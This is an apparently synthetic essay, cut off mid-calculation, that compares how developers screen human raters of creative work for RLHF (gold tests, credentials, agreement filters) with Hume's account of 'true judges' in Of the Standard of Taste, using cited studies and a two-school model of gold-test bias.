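# Screening Raters of Creative Work by Agreement with Gold Judgments, and Hume's True Judges

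## Hume's true judges and the people who rate creative work for AI training

Developers who want an AI model to write better stories or lay out better pages pay raters to judge or compare works, then use the judgments to train or test the model. The developers, or the data companies that supply the raters, screen them by giving qualification tests, checking degrees or publications, and removing people whose judgments differ too much from everyone else's. This kind of screening presupposes some view of what good taste is and how to recognise a person who has it.

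The classic philosophical treatment of that matter is *Of the Standard of Taste*, a short 1757 essay by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume proposed that the shared judgment of "true judges", critics with five particular qualities, settles what is good in art. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, he wrote the essay in some haste to fill out a volume after withdrawing pieces on suicide and the immortality of the soul from it, and he never changed its argument.

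### Hume's problem and his answer

Hume starts from two convictions that most people hold at once. One is that beauty belongs to sentiment, by which he means feeling. Beauty, he writes, "is no quality in things themselves". A belief about the height of a mountain can be wrong because it refers to something outside the believer. Pleasure in a poem refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand readers can feel differently about the same poem without any of them being mistaken.

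The other conviction is that some preferences are ridiculous. Hume's example compares John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet, with John Milton. He thinks anyone who called the two equal in genius would be as wrong as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife. He grants that such people exist, but says "no one pays attention to such a taste". He adds that people still accept the natural equality of tastes when two works "seem near an equality", though it looks absurd when the works are far apart in quality.

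Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, sets out the steps by which Hume tries to keep both convictions. Some works, Homer's among them, have pleased readers across many centuries, which is evidence that certain qualities tend to please human minds in general. Readers still disagree because many of them cannot properly take those qualities in, much as a man with a fever cannot judge flavours. The thing to do, then, is to find the people whose faculties are in order. Hume gives five marks of such a person:

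- Delicacy of taste is the power to notice small ingredients in a mixture. In a story from *Don Quixote*, two kinsmen of Sancho Panza praise a cask of wine, except that one tastes leather in it and the other iron. The company laughs at them until the emptied cask turns out to contain an old key on a leather thong.
- Practice is long acquaintance with one kind of art. A first reading goes by in "a flutter or hurry of thought", and a florid piece that pleases then may soon pall.
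- Comparison is knowledge of better and worse work of the same kind. A person who has met only crude painting admires it, having nothing to hold it against.
- Freedom from prejudice is the ability to leave one's own situation. A critic reading a speech composed for another nation has to take up the position of its audience, and a critic who is the author's friend has to forget the friendship.
- Good sense is reasoning about how the parts of a work serve its purpose. Oratory aims to persuade and history to instruct, so a critic must ask how well the means suit the end.

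Windsor points out that, of Hume's five characteristics of a true judge, only delicacy belongs to taste itself. Practice and comparison are procedures for improving taste, while good sense and freedom from prejudice are qualities of reasoning that taste often needs in order to work. A person could therefore spend years practicing and comparing works and still have little delicacy.

Few people have all five qualities, and Hume's standard is the "joint verdict" of those who do. He accepts that they will sometimes disagree without anyone being at fault, since a reader's favourite may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Scholars dispute how far such allowances go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one camp that takes the true judges to be ideal figures who never disagree, and another that takes them to be real people with preferences they cannot escape. *The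 Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) goes further than either, arguing that the joint verdict is a standard because it includes the blameless differences, whether or not the judges converge. On that reading, a panel of excellent critics could disagree about two poems without any of them being wrong.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The usual way to train a model on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has commissioned preference data, gives an example in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. On 26 February 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT with GPT-4o for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, he shows the two poems without saying which model wrote which, and asks which is better.

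Both poems describe a goldfish as "bright and bold". Poem A is in tidy rhymed couplets and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart, though the last line of its first stanza slips from the past tense into the present. Poem B rhymes only occasionally, and its last line is only loosely connected to the sentence before. But its fish has three seconds of memory, so every lap of the bowl is new to it, which explains its optimism. A reader who minds faults of form will probably prefer A, and one who forgives them for the sake of a good idea will prefer B. Hume describes both kinds of reader. One is "extremely studious of correctness", and the other "pardons twenty absurdities and defects" for a single fine stroke. He thought such preferences were innocent and that no standard could decide between them.

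Suppose the rater picks A. She may be able to say how strongly she prefers it (early work on Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale), but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary one before training. The resulting record contains the prompt, the chosen poem and the rejected poem, but not her reasons.

The developer then uses many thousands of such records to train a reward model, which predicts which of two outputs raters would prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as a language model with a small added layer, so that it produces a single score r where it would otherwise produce text. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 converts two scores into a probability:

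P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The probability that a rater prefers poem A depends only on the gap between the two poems' scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of one point in A's favour gives about 0.73, and a gap of two gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to assign higher probability to the raters' choices, which raises the scores of chosen poems and lowers those of rejected ones.

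If ten raters see the goldfish pair and seven choose A, the score gap that best fits their votes is the natural logarithm of 7/3, or about 0.85 in A's favour. If the developer had admitted ten other people and three of them had chosen A, the best fit would be the same gap in B's favour. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer one group over the other. The choice of raters also affects other poems, because the reward model scores poems that no rater has seen, using whatever features separated the chosen poems from the rejected ones. In the last step, the model under training writes new poems, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of poem more likely. If the raters liked neat couplets, the developer should expect the model to write them. According to Lambert's lecture, the single score has to reflect helpfulness, tone, length and taste, as well as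 the rater's psychology and culture and even the design of the interface.

### Where no program can check the answer

For some requests the rater's taste hardly matters. Another of Lambert's goldfish prompts requires each sentence to start with the letter g. A program can check that rule, so a developer can label one poem as chosen and another as rejected without asking anyone. Lambert remarks in passing that the poem written without the rule was also worse. He may well be right, but that is his own judgment, and checking first letters can't confirm it.

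*UniCreative* (2026), which describes a method for training models to write, states that creative writing has no definitive ground truth of the kind that mathematics and code have. It therefore compares works in pairs, since a mark of eight out of ten means little without a fixed reference. Comparison makes an individual rater's answers more consistent, but it doesn't show whether those answers are good. As Lambert observes, the chosen output is only better than the one shown beside it, and both may be poor.

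Hume's qualification about near equals also applies here. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), a study of how evaluators judge AI-made creative work, found that evaluators cited definite failures such as unreadable text or a mismatch with the prompt. Once outputs passed a threshold of technical competence, rankings increasingly followed individual preference. One evaluator of app designs admitted to judging by "personal opinion and taste". The Ogilby and Milton argument works well for outputs below that threshold. But capable models produce most of their work above it, where raters must compare near equals, and Hume says people readily grant that tastes are equal in such cases.

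Reward models seem to learn the easier part of judging creative work. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested them on pairs of texts matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length, so that the texts differed only in subjective quality. The models' accuracy fell by 42 percentage points, which suggests, according to the paper, that preference training mostly teaches them to detect errors.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) shows most clearly how much the choice of rater can change the result. In the study, 28 readers who had trained for a master of fine arts, the usual American graduate degree for writers, and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI-written passages. When the AI models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human text. The general readers favoured the AI text for writing quality, choosing it in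 50 to 62% of trials, depending on the model. Reward models built on the two groups' preferences would push a writing model in opposite directions.

Other studies contradict each other along similar lines. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) traces much of the conflict to differences between two types of reader, one of which consists largely of lay readers who value accessible and linguistically rich prose. A developer who chooses a rater pool (the raters admitted to a project after screening) therefore partly determines the verdict, though none of this establishes that the trained readers are the true judges.

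### Three screens

Developers choose raters in three main ways. A gold test asks candidates to judge works that already have a designated right answer, called the gold judgment, and scores them by how often they match it. A credential requirement admits people by degree, publication, prize, sales or years of work. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), for instance, had expert screenwriters choose between stories in 500 pairs, treated their choices as correct, and measured a reward model's accuracy as the share of pairs on which it matched them. An agreement filter drops raters whose agreement with the other raters falls below a threshold, or sometimes drops items on which raters agree too little.

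Set against Hume's marks, the screens look for the following:

| Hume's mark | Gold test | Credential requirement | Agreement filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delicacy of taste | Yes, if the works differ in small things | No | No |
| Practice | No | Yes | Partly: unpractised raters may answer erratically |
| Comparison | No | Partly: a degree suggests wide reading | No |
| Freedom from prejudice | No | No | No |
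| Good sense | Yes, if the gold judgment turns on the work's purpose | No | Partly: it catches inattention |

A "yes" here means only that the screen is meant to test for the mark. The fourth row is empty. An agreement filter will remove a rater whose bias the other raters don't share, but a bias shared by the whole pool makes the raters agree more. If the people who wrote the gold judgments also share that bias, a gold test favors raters who have it.

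Such biases exist and can be sizable. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), participants who were told that poems came from named poets rated them 0.81 points higher on a seven-point scale than participants who were told that an AI program had written them. These readers resemble Hume's critic who cannot forget the author. Hiding the source would remove that cue, but readers still guess. Participants who were told nothing about the source rated the poems they thought were written by humans 0.89 points higher than those they thought were written by a machine. This difference is weaker evidence of prejudice because they rated the poems before guessing the source, and liking a poem may have led them to attribute it to a person.

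### Raters as true judges

In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) explicitly draws the comparison with Hume, describing RLHF as an institutional mechanism for aggregating the judgments of many true judges, "effectively industrializing Hume's standard". The comparison appears in the theoretical introduction to an experiment on a different question, whether 117 people would pay more for AI text that they found beautiful. Karim found no significant relationship. The paper addresses the RLHF raters' qualifications only in a parenthesis, which describes a rater as "presumably an expert in the domain".

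Lambert reports that professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular models, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected the data. Outsiders mostly cannot find out who the raters were, let alone how well they judge.

Karim's participants give some reason to doubt untested raters. They were American adults from an online recruitment platform who had used an AI system before. Their ratings of clarity and prose quality were so closely correlated that a single factor accounted for 63.2% of the variance across all the qualities they rated. They may not have been able to tell the two qualities apart the way Sancho's kinsmen told iron from leather. But the texts were an explanation of opportunity cost, an email to a manager and some travel advice, and clarity and good prose may coincide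 in writing of that sort.

Hume asked how true judges can be recognized: "By what marks are they to be known? How distinguish them from pretenders?" He called the question embarrassing, and later critics have added that his definition is circular, because it identifies good judges by the works they approve and good works by the judges who approve them. Hume's answer is that these are "questions of fact, not of sentiment". Whether someone has a delicate palate or a prejudiced mind is open to evidence and argument, even among people with the same tastes. If that is right, a developer who accepts one candidate rater and rejects another is making a factual claim about both, and should be able to give evidence for it.

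## Who writes the gold answers, and what agreement with them measures

A candidate's score on a gold test measures how closely she agrees with the people who made the gold judgments. If the test asks her to choose between two short stories, a person or committee has already read both and preferred one. There is usually no separate fact to check that preference against, like the key found when the cask was emptied in Hume's wine story. Anyone can count the matches, so the score resembles the kind of evidence Hume asked for, but its value as evidence of taste depends on who made the gold judgments.

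### Researchers who wrote their own gold

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on human choices. Two of their four tasks concerned style. The model wrote four continuations of a passage of fiction, and a labeler picked the best, looking for a happy tone in one task and vivid description in the other. The other two tasks were summarizing news articles and Reddit posts.

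The researchers hired labelers through Scale AI, a company that sells labeled data. They sent Scale written instructions and about 100 example comparisons of their own (elsewhere the paper says about 50 for the style tasks). Scale taught the task to a few labelers it trusted, had them judge a large number of items, and kept the items on which several of them agreed. It mixed these benchmark items into the work of freelancers and dropped the freelancers who did badly on them. Scale also occasionally checked its data against a few gold judgments by the researchers. A freelancer's score therefore measured her agreement with the trusted labelers, who had learned the task from the researchers' instructions and examples.

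For the description task, the researchers told labelers to count only physical details and to look for continuations that give a strong sense of how a scene looks, sounds or smells. These instructions passed on a particular taste in prose. In one scene, a traveler glances behind her to check for pursuers. The untrained model continued, "There were no signs of anyone." The trained model continued, "Kaya crouched low, her eyes wide in the moonlight." The line about Kaya is clearly better by the instructions, but a reader who likes spare prose could reasonably choose the other one, and she would lose a mark for it on a gold test.

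The researchers often disagreed with one another. When choosing among four options, two researchers picked the same one 62% of the time for happy tone and 61% for the Reddit summaries, compared with 25% for random picks. At that rate, a researcher who took a twenty-question test written by a colleague would have scored about twelve. The paper reports agreement with the hired labelers inconsistently. Its main text gives agreement between researchers and labelers as 38% for tone and 46% for summaries, but its appendix gives those two numbers as the rates at which labelers agreed with each other, and lists agreement between researchers and labelers as 44% and 38%. The appendix is more likely to be right, since it lists every kind of pairing separately with margins of error.

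OpenAI used a more formal screen three years later for InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model trained as a general assistant. Nearly half of the prompts in its comparison data asked the model to generate text, and the sample prompts include a request for a short story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe choosing about 40 contractors. Candidates flagged passages that might upset people and ranked several outputs by overall quality, and the researchers compared both sets of answers with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked from 1 to 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the flags and on the rankings,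 and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written replies, but made the final selection subjectively.

A cutoff of 75% is high for judgments of quality. Ouyang and colleagues compare their raters with researchers on an earlier summarization project, who agreed with each other 73% of the time. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a candidate had to agree with the researchers about as often as researchers agree with each other.

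It is also unclear whether screening made the raters more consistent. The researchers hired a second group from the same vendors, without a screening test, to see whether people who had produced none of the training data would also like the model. They did, at about the same rate. Members of this unscreened group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. The comparison wasn't designed to test screening, and the researchers had selected the screened raters partly for sensitivity to harmful content, which may cause disagreements of its own. But these figures don't support the idea that choosing people who agree with the researchers produces people who agree with each other. The paper states whose preferences the model learned: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

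### Experts, supervisors and committees

In later projects, people better qualified than the researchers have often written the gold answers. *Help Me Write a Story* (2025) is a study of how well language models give feedback on fiction. Its evaluators completed a tutorial and then had to pass a quiz on three stories drawn at random from a set that experts had annotated. After every batch of work, the researchers checked each evaluator's agreement with the others and time spent per story, graded the unusual cases by hand, and replaced about 360 responses from people who failed the checks.

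For *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of language models in Russian, a supervisor in each domain wrote the examination tasks, with reference answers and comments on every criterion. When a candidate's mark differed from the reference, the supervisor read the candidate's comments to see how much they really disagreed. Reading the comments matters because a candidate may give a story a lower mark than the supervisor did for a reason the supervisor would accept.

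*Beyond Correctness*, which found that reward models did poorly on its matched pairs of texts, also asked annotators for reasons. To qualify, they had to criticize sample texts and justify their criticism in a way that aligned with the paper's rubric, its written guide to scoring. The rubric gives its lowest grade to writing that is technically correct and "follows a rigid template". Many people who love detective stories admire stories that follow a template well. However fluently they explained that preference, their explanation would not fit the rubric.

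For *RAVEL* (2026), the team hired 36 people with at least a bachelor's degree, described as experts in writing, to score texts written by language models. The five who had agreed most with the other annotators then re-checked all the annotations that the team meant to release, so anyone who often disagreed with the others would not have been chosen, however perceptive they were.

The most elaborate recent procedure comes from Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) apply it only to AI answers about the news, though they intend it for any field where expert judgment is scarce. They first interview senior practitioners, including former intelligence directors and heads of hospitals, about particular AI outputs. A small internal group turns the interviews into written standards. A largely separate pool of experts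 applies the standards to model answers, and a senior expert settles any disagreements. Sometimes experts disagree for deep and respectable reasons, which Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues call "reasonable pluralism". A larger group then considers the item, and if it cannot agree either, a majority vote decides the gold answer.

Under the neutrality standard, an answer fails if the model refuses a user's request to argue for a position, because the experts regard refusal as a departure from neutrality. Many editors would call refusal neutral, and the authors accept that reasonable people can draw these lines elsewhere. Two experts who had not helped write the standards then judged neutrality independently and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that outsiders can apply the standards consistently, but it doesn't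 support the rule about refusals, since two outsiders applying the opposite rule might have agreed just as well. Goldfarb and colleagues leave open whether another panel of equally qualified experts would have produced different gold answers.

Unusually, the company judges prospective panel members on how thorough and disciplined their reasoning is, not on whether their answers match its own, even though the exercises it gives them include cases with scores already attached. It evidently doubts that matching is the right thing to measure in people who will later set the standard.

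Outsiders can find out who wrote the gold answers only where developers have published the details, which is uncommon. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation for six families of language models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. He found reasonably clear accounts of the form in which annotators gave their preferences, but little about how developers selected and trained the annotators. The InstructGPT appendix is an exception, though large laboratories may have changed their practices since.

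### Two schools sit the same test

A small calculation shows what a gold test does when good readers belong to different schools of taste. Suppose that school A cares most about finish and school B forgives rough work for the sake of an idea, like the two kinds of reader who would disagree about the goldfish poems. The schools disagree about a fraction d of pairs of works, where d is less than half. Each rater has reliability r, the fraction of the time she gives the answer her school would give after careful reading. The rest of the time she gives the opposite answer by mistake. School A wrote the gold judgments.

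A rater from school A scores r on average. A rater from school B also scores r on the pairs that both schools see alike. On the disputed pairs her school's answer counts as wrong, so she gains a mark only when she slips, which happens a fraction 1 − r of the time. Her average score is therefore

(1 − d)r + d(1 − r) = r − d(2r − 1)

If r is 0.9 and d is 0.3, the A rater scores 0.90 and the equally careful B rater scores 0.66. A careless A rater with a reliability of only 0.76 scores 0.76, ten points more than the careful B rater. With these reliabilities, the careless A rater scores higher whenever the schools disagree on more than 17.5% of pairs. Each point of reliability gained by taking more care adds a full point to an A rater's score but only 1 − 2d, here 0.4 of a point, to a B rater's, because more care makes the B rater disagree with the gold answers more often on the disputed pairs.

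The table gives each candidate's chance of passing a twenty-pair test with a pass mark of 15. Its last two columns show where the wrong answers fall on a typical test with 14 agreed pairs and 6 disputed ones.

| Candidate | Average score | Chance of passing | Wrong on 14 agreed pairs | Wrong on 6 disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful A (r = 0.9) | 0.90 | 99% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Careful B (r = 0.9) | 0.66 | 28% | 1.4 | 5.4 |
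| Careless A (r = 0.76) | 0.76 | 66% | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Very careless A (r = 0.66) | 0.66 | 28% | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Random clicker | 0.50 | 2% | 7.0 | 3.0 |

If careful readers from the two schools apply in equal numbers, school A makes up about 78% of the pool after one test and about 93% after a second test with new pairs. Over the same two rounds, the rate at which two raters from the pool agree rises from 72% to 79%. A developer watching that rate would probably conclude that the raters were getting better, although each one judges exactly as she did before.

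These figures come from a simplified model with only two schools. It assumes that members of the same school disagree only through slips, and that slips are independent and equally likely on every pair. The chances of passing also assume that each candidate gets a random set of pairs from a large bank, so some meet fewer disputed pairs than others. If everyone takes the same test with exactly six disputed pairs, the careful B rater can't benefit from drawing fewer of them and passes only 15% of the time, and A raters make up 87% of the pool after one round.

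The test looks much fairer if raters of both schools waver on disputed pairs, as they may when the two pieces are nearly equal. If reliability falls to 0.6 on those pairs and stays at 0.9 on the rest, A raters average 0.81 and B raters 0.75, a gap of only six points. The penalty on school B is large when both schools hold their opposite views firmly, as seems likely of the trained and general readers who preferred different passages in the study of AI models trained on copyrighted books. The value of 0.3 for d is also only an illustration. Nobody appears to have measured d for a gold test of creative work, although a developer could do so by giving the test to competent people with known and differing tastes.

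The second and fourth rows of the table matter most for reading a result. A careful B rater and a very careless A rater have the same average score and the same chance of passing, so a developer can't tell from the total which of them has failed. But the B rater gets nine in ten of the agreed pairs right and nine in ten of the disputed pairs wrong, while the careless A rater gets about a third of each kind wrong.

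A developer who doesn't know in advance which pairs the schools dispute can compare the failed candidates' answers with each other. Two careful B raters give the same answer on 82% of pairs, because they miss the same ones. Two A raters with a reliability of 0.66 agree on only 55%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. If the failed candidates agree with each other about as often as the B raters do, they probably share a standard, and the developer should find out what it is before turning them away. Most of the screening procedures described above end in a count or a cutoff, though, and a count doesn't preserve the individual answers needed for this comparison.

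The agreement rates in the appendix to Ziegler and colleagues' paper allow a rough check of this kind on real raters. Excess agreement is the amount by which a rate exceeds the 25% expected by chance. If authors and labelers were aiming at the same answers and differed only in how often they made errors, the excess between an author and a labeler should be the geometric mean of the excess between two authors and the excess between two labelers. For happy tone, the excess is 37 points between authors and 13 between labelers, so an author and a labeler should agree about 47% of the time. The appendix reports 44%, with a margin of 5 points. For the Reddit summaries, the excesses are 36 and 21 points, so the expected agreement is about 52%, but the reported figure is 38%, again with a margin of 5 points.

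On tone, then, the labelers seem to have applied the researchers' standard, only less consistently. On summaries, they agreed with each other more than with the researchers, which suggests that they shared a standard the researchers did not hold. The estimate comes from a sample of 100 queries and assumes that researchers and labelers found the same items difficult, so it is weak evidence on its own. But the researchers came to suspect something similar for other reasons. Their trained model tended to copy whole sentences from the source, and labelers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. Checking whether a summary copies its source is quick, and the researchers concluded that some labelers had probably been doing mainly that.

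Still, the labelers had some reason to prefer the copied summaries. Their instructions were to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 of the copied Reddit summaries, they found 26 accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. Scale's benchmark items did not catch the labelers' preference, whether it came from laziness or a defensible concern for accuracy. The researchers blame the speed at which they were collecting data. Scale's method of making the benchmark may have contributed, because gold answers based on agreement among several labelers cannot expose a habit those labelers share.

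A low score can easily be mistaken for a lack of discernment, as a more recent example shows. Goldfarb and colleagues asked an AI agent to devise its own method of rating news sources, then compared its results with their experts' gold labels. The agent agreed with the experts about which sources were bad only about as often as chance would predict (a kappa of 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), while a judge built on the experts' standards reached 0.79. Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that capability alone cannot recover expert standards. That may well be true, but the agent had received neither gold labels nor the experts' definition of a bad source, which covered all commercial and informal content, as well as state-controlled outlets and sources writing outside their core competence. A competent librarian who thinks some company websites are good sources would have lost marks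 in the same way.

### High scores without taste

Agreement with gold answers can give a high score to a rater with no taste, as well as a low score to one with good taste of another kind. One example of the high score is TasteBench, a set of 250 pairs of posters, brand designs, book material and technical work. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had three experts choose the better item in each pair and took the majority choice as gold. The paper is a preprint by employees of a company, Chance AI, who built the set to test AI models, not raters.

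They then tried strategies that involve no judgment of the works. Always choosing the first item scored 0.956, because the people assembling the pairs had usually put the better item first, and had always done so for books, brands and technical work. Picking the item whose filename contained a telltale word scored 0.912. Both scores are higher than the careful A rater's 0.90 in the two-school model, and a person who always chose the first item would be almost certain to pass a twenty-pair test drawn from the set.

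Both faults are easy to repair, and the authors deserve credit for looking for them and publishing what they found. On the 107 pairs for which they had the details, shuffling the two sides lowered the score for always choosing the first item from 0.916 to 0.495. Any developer who runs a gold test can shuffle the sides too, and check what a candidate would score by following position or file names.

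A third problem, which is harder to fix, is that the pairs were too easy, according to Wu and colleagues. The experts were unanimous on 247 of the 250 pairs, and when the researchers shuffled the sides for five AI models, all five scored 100% on books, brands and technical work. They advise treating a category where every model scores 100% as unmeasured. Nearly every pair resembles Hume's comparison of Ogilby with Milton, so a candidate who gets them right has shown that she can recognize a clear failure. The test doesn't measure whether she can choose well between two competent book covers, which is what a developer with a capable model needs from her.

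The benchmark excludes a pair if fewer than 60% of the experts agree on it, but this rule excluded none. When three people each choose one of two items, at least two must agree, which is already more than 60%. The experts may also have had little to decide. In a check of 225 pairs, their verdicts always matched the answer intended by the people who built the pairs, so those people had in effect set most of the gold answers before the experts judged them.

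The answer format can also let candidates pass without judging the texts well. In an earlier version of their project, Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to rate texts from 1 to 10, and found it hard to tell from the ratings how well a labeler was doing. They point out that if many scores fell on a few values, say 7 and 8, a labeler could fool the quality filter with a simple strategy. For example, the labeler could give every text a 7.

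### When both answers are defensible

A gold test usually makes the candidate say which of two poems is better, even if she thinks a good case exists for either. Whoever wrote the gold answer had to choose too. On pairs like that, agreement depends on how the two people break a tie.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, studied this problem in AI judges, which are language models that rate other models' output in place of people. The standard way to check such a judge is to collect several human ratings of each item, combine them into one gold label, and count how often the judge matches it. They compared this with asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. The marked answers form a response set. For example, a rater who thinks a comment could fairly count as either toxic or harmless ticks both boxes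 instead of having to pick one, as on the usual form.

The choice of scoring method can reverse a ranking of judges, as an invented example shows. Of 100 pairs of poems, 60 have a clear winner and 40 could go either way. When the human raters are forced to choose on those 40, they always pick the tidier poem. Judge X gets all 60 clear pairs right and picks the more original poem in the other 40. Judge Y gets only 45 of the clear pairs right but, like the humans, picks the tidier poem in the other 40. Against forced-choice gold, X scores 60% and Y scores 85%. If the developer instead counts any answer the humans would accept, X scores 100% and Y still scores 85%. A developer relying on the forced-choice scores would therefore select Y, even though it gets 15 clear pairs wrong and X gets none wrong.

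The first version of the paper used five commercial models to rate the toxicity of online comments, and the judge chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen with response sets. The later version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, extended the work to 11 rating tasks and nine models and reports a loss of 31%. Both figures are maximums, so a typical loss would be smaller.

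These experiments tested AI judges, and they covered toxicity rather than beauty. The same reasoning should apply to people who take a gold test, because the arithmetic is the same for any kind of judge. It may well apply more strongly to creative work, where Hume expected blameless differences. But the 31% comes partly from models and humans breaking ties differently, and two groups of human readers might break them more alike. No developer seems to have selected human raters of fiction or design by both methods and compared the results.

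### What gold tests do well

Online annotation attracts people who click at random to collect the fee, and many developers use gold tests only to screen them out, not to find good taste as much of this criticism assumes. Gold tests work very well for this purpose. Someone guessing on twenty pairs gets at least 15 right about 2% of the time, and passes two such tests in a row about once in 2,300 attempts. This is the clearest result in the two-school table, and it holds whichever school wrote the gold answers.

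Random answers can greatly weaken the training signal. If all raters agree on which of two works is better and each reports that view with a reliability of 0.9, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a score gap of about 2.2. If half the raters guess instead, only 70% of the votes go to the better work and the gap shrinks to about 0.85. The reward model still learns which work to prefer, but the developer has paid for votes that carried no information.

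A defender of gold tests can also argue that a reward model needs raters who mostly agree. If careful raters come from schools A and B in equal numbers, their votes on a disputed pair split evenly and the score gap is zero. The model then learns nothing from the pairs on which taste matters most. A developer who wants prose with a definite character has to prefer some readers to others, and choosing them with a test at least makes the preference explicit. This is a strong argument for having a standard, and a company is entitled to decide what its product should sound like. The instruction to count only physical details set such a standard, and a labeler who ignored it was doing the job badly, however good her taste was. But then a pass shows that a rater can apply the company's standard, and the developer can't also offer it as evidence that she is a true judge.

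Developers who only want to remove inattentive people can use gold items on which nearly everyone agrees. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of AI assistance in labeling quotations, gave each annotator 20 items with two check questions mixed in. The researchers chose the check questions from items that had drawn near-unanimous agreement in an earlier trial, 13 or 14 of 15 annotators for one of the two sets of texts. They describe these questions as a minimum threshold, a proxy for basic understanding of the task. Overall agreement on the task was only low to medium.

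In the two-school model, this amounts to setting d close to zero. Careful raters from both schools then pass 99% of the time and careless ones fail as often as before, so the test is no longer unfair to school B. But it also no longer has any bearing on taste, because it contains no pairs on which two attentive readers with different tastes would disagree. Restoring such pairs makes the test more probing, but again penalizes raters from outside the school that wrote the answers.

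Asking candidates for more than a choice eases the problem somewhat. The supervisors who read comments for *Eye of Judgement* could tell considered disagreement from inattention, but this took a lot of expert time. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a text or to propose a correction. They noted that two people who disagree about a story's worst fault may still agree that the other has found a real one.

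## Agreement among raters as a joint verdict

A developer without gold judgments can still measure how often raters agree with one another, which doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which of two stories is better. High agreement resembles Hume's joint verdict, except that Hume wanted agreement among people who had already shown they were competent, whereas developers often use agreement to decide who is competent.

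### How to count it

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It can overstate how much their judgments match. Suppose two editors read the same 100 stories and each accepts ten. Both accept only four of the stories, and each accepts six that the other rejects. They agree on 88 stories, but 84 of those are joint rejections. Two editors who each accepted ten stories at random would agree on about 82.

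Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept her usual rate of acceptance but ignored the stories. For the editors, p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ is 0.06 / 0.18, or about 0.33. When raters choose between two works shown in random order, p_e is 0.5, and the same 88% agreement would give a κ of 0.76. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for any number of raters, even if each has seen only some of the items.

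Some developers only report agreement and leave the data unchanged. Others drop the items on which raters disagree, which changes the works the reward model learns from. Still others drop the raters who disagree with the rest, which changes whose taste the model learns.

### Who has to agree

An agreement filter would have removed both of Sancho's kinsmen, since each tasted something in the wine that nobody else noticed. Hume thought such delicacy was rare, so in an unselected crowd a true judge will often be in the minority.

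Reporting agreement fits Hume's account well if the developer has other evidence that the raters are competent. Dropping contested items fits it in part, since Hume accepted that judges may have no joint verdict on works of nearly equal merit. But an item may also be contested because one rater noticed a real quality that the others missed. Dropping raters for disagreement reverses Hume's procedure, which is to find the judges first and then ask what they agree on.

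The closest counterpart in psychology is the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile developed around 1980 to measure creativity in experiments. She proposed that a product is creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is. In a typical study, people make collages or write short poems, and judges who know the field rate them separately, comparing the works with each other rather than with an outside ideal. The experimenter doesn't define creativity for the judges or train them to agree, but checks afterwards how well they did agree. Poor agreement is a reason to doubt the whole measurement.

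The technique depends on choosing "appropriate" judges, by which Amabile meant people familiar with the domain. This covers Hume's practice and comparison but not delicacy or freedom from prejudice. Familiarity is also hard to define in borderline cases. A professor of literature and a person who has read 400 serial romances online are familiar with different kinds of writing, and they may well disagree about a romance. The technique can't determine which of them to invite, because it measures agreement only after someone has chosen the judges.

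### A pool with a majority school

The two-school model shows how an agreement filter works on a pool whose competence nobody has examined. Suppose a large pool is 60% school A and 40% school B. As before, everyone has a reliability of 0.9 and the schools disagree about 30% of pairs. Two raters from the same school give the same verdict on 82% of pairs, and two raters from different schools on about 63%. An A rater's average agreement with the rest of the pool is

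0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.63 ≈ 0.74

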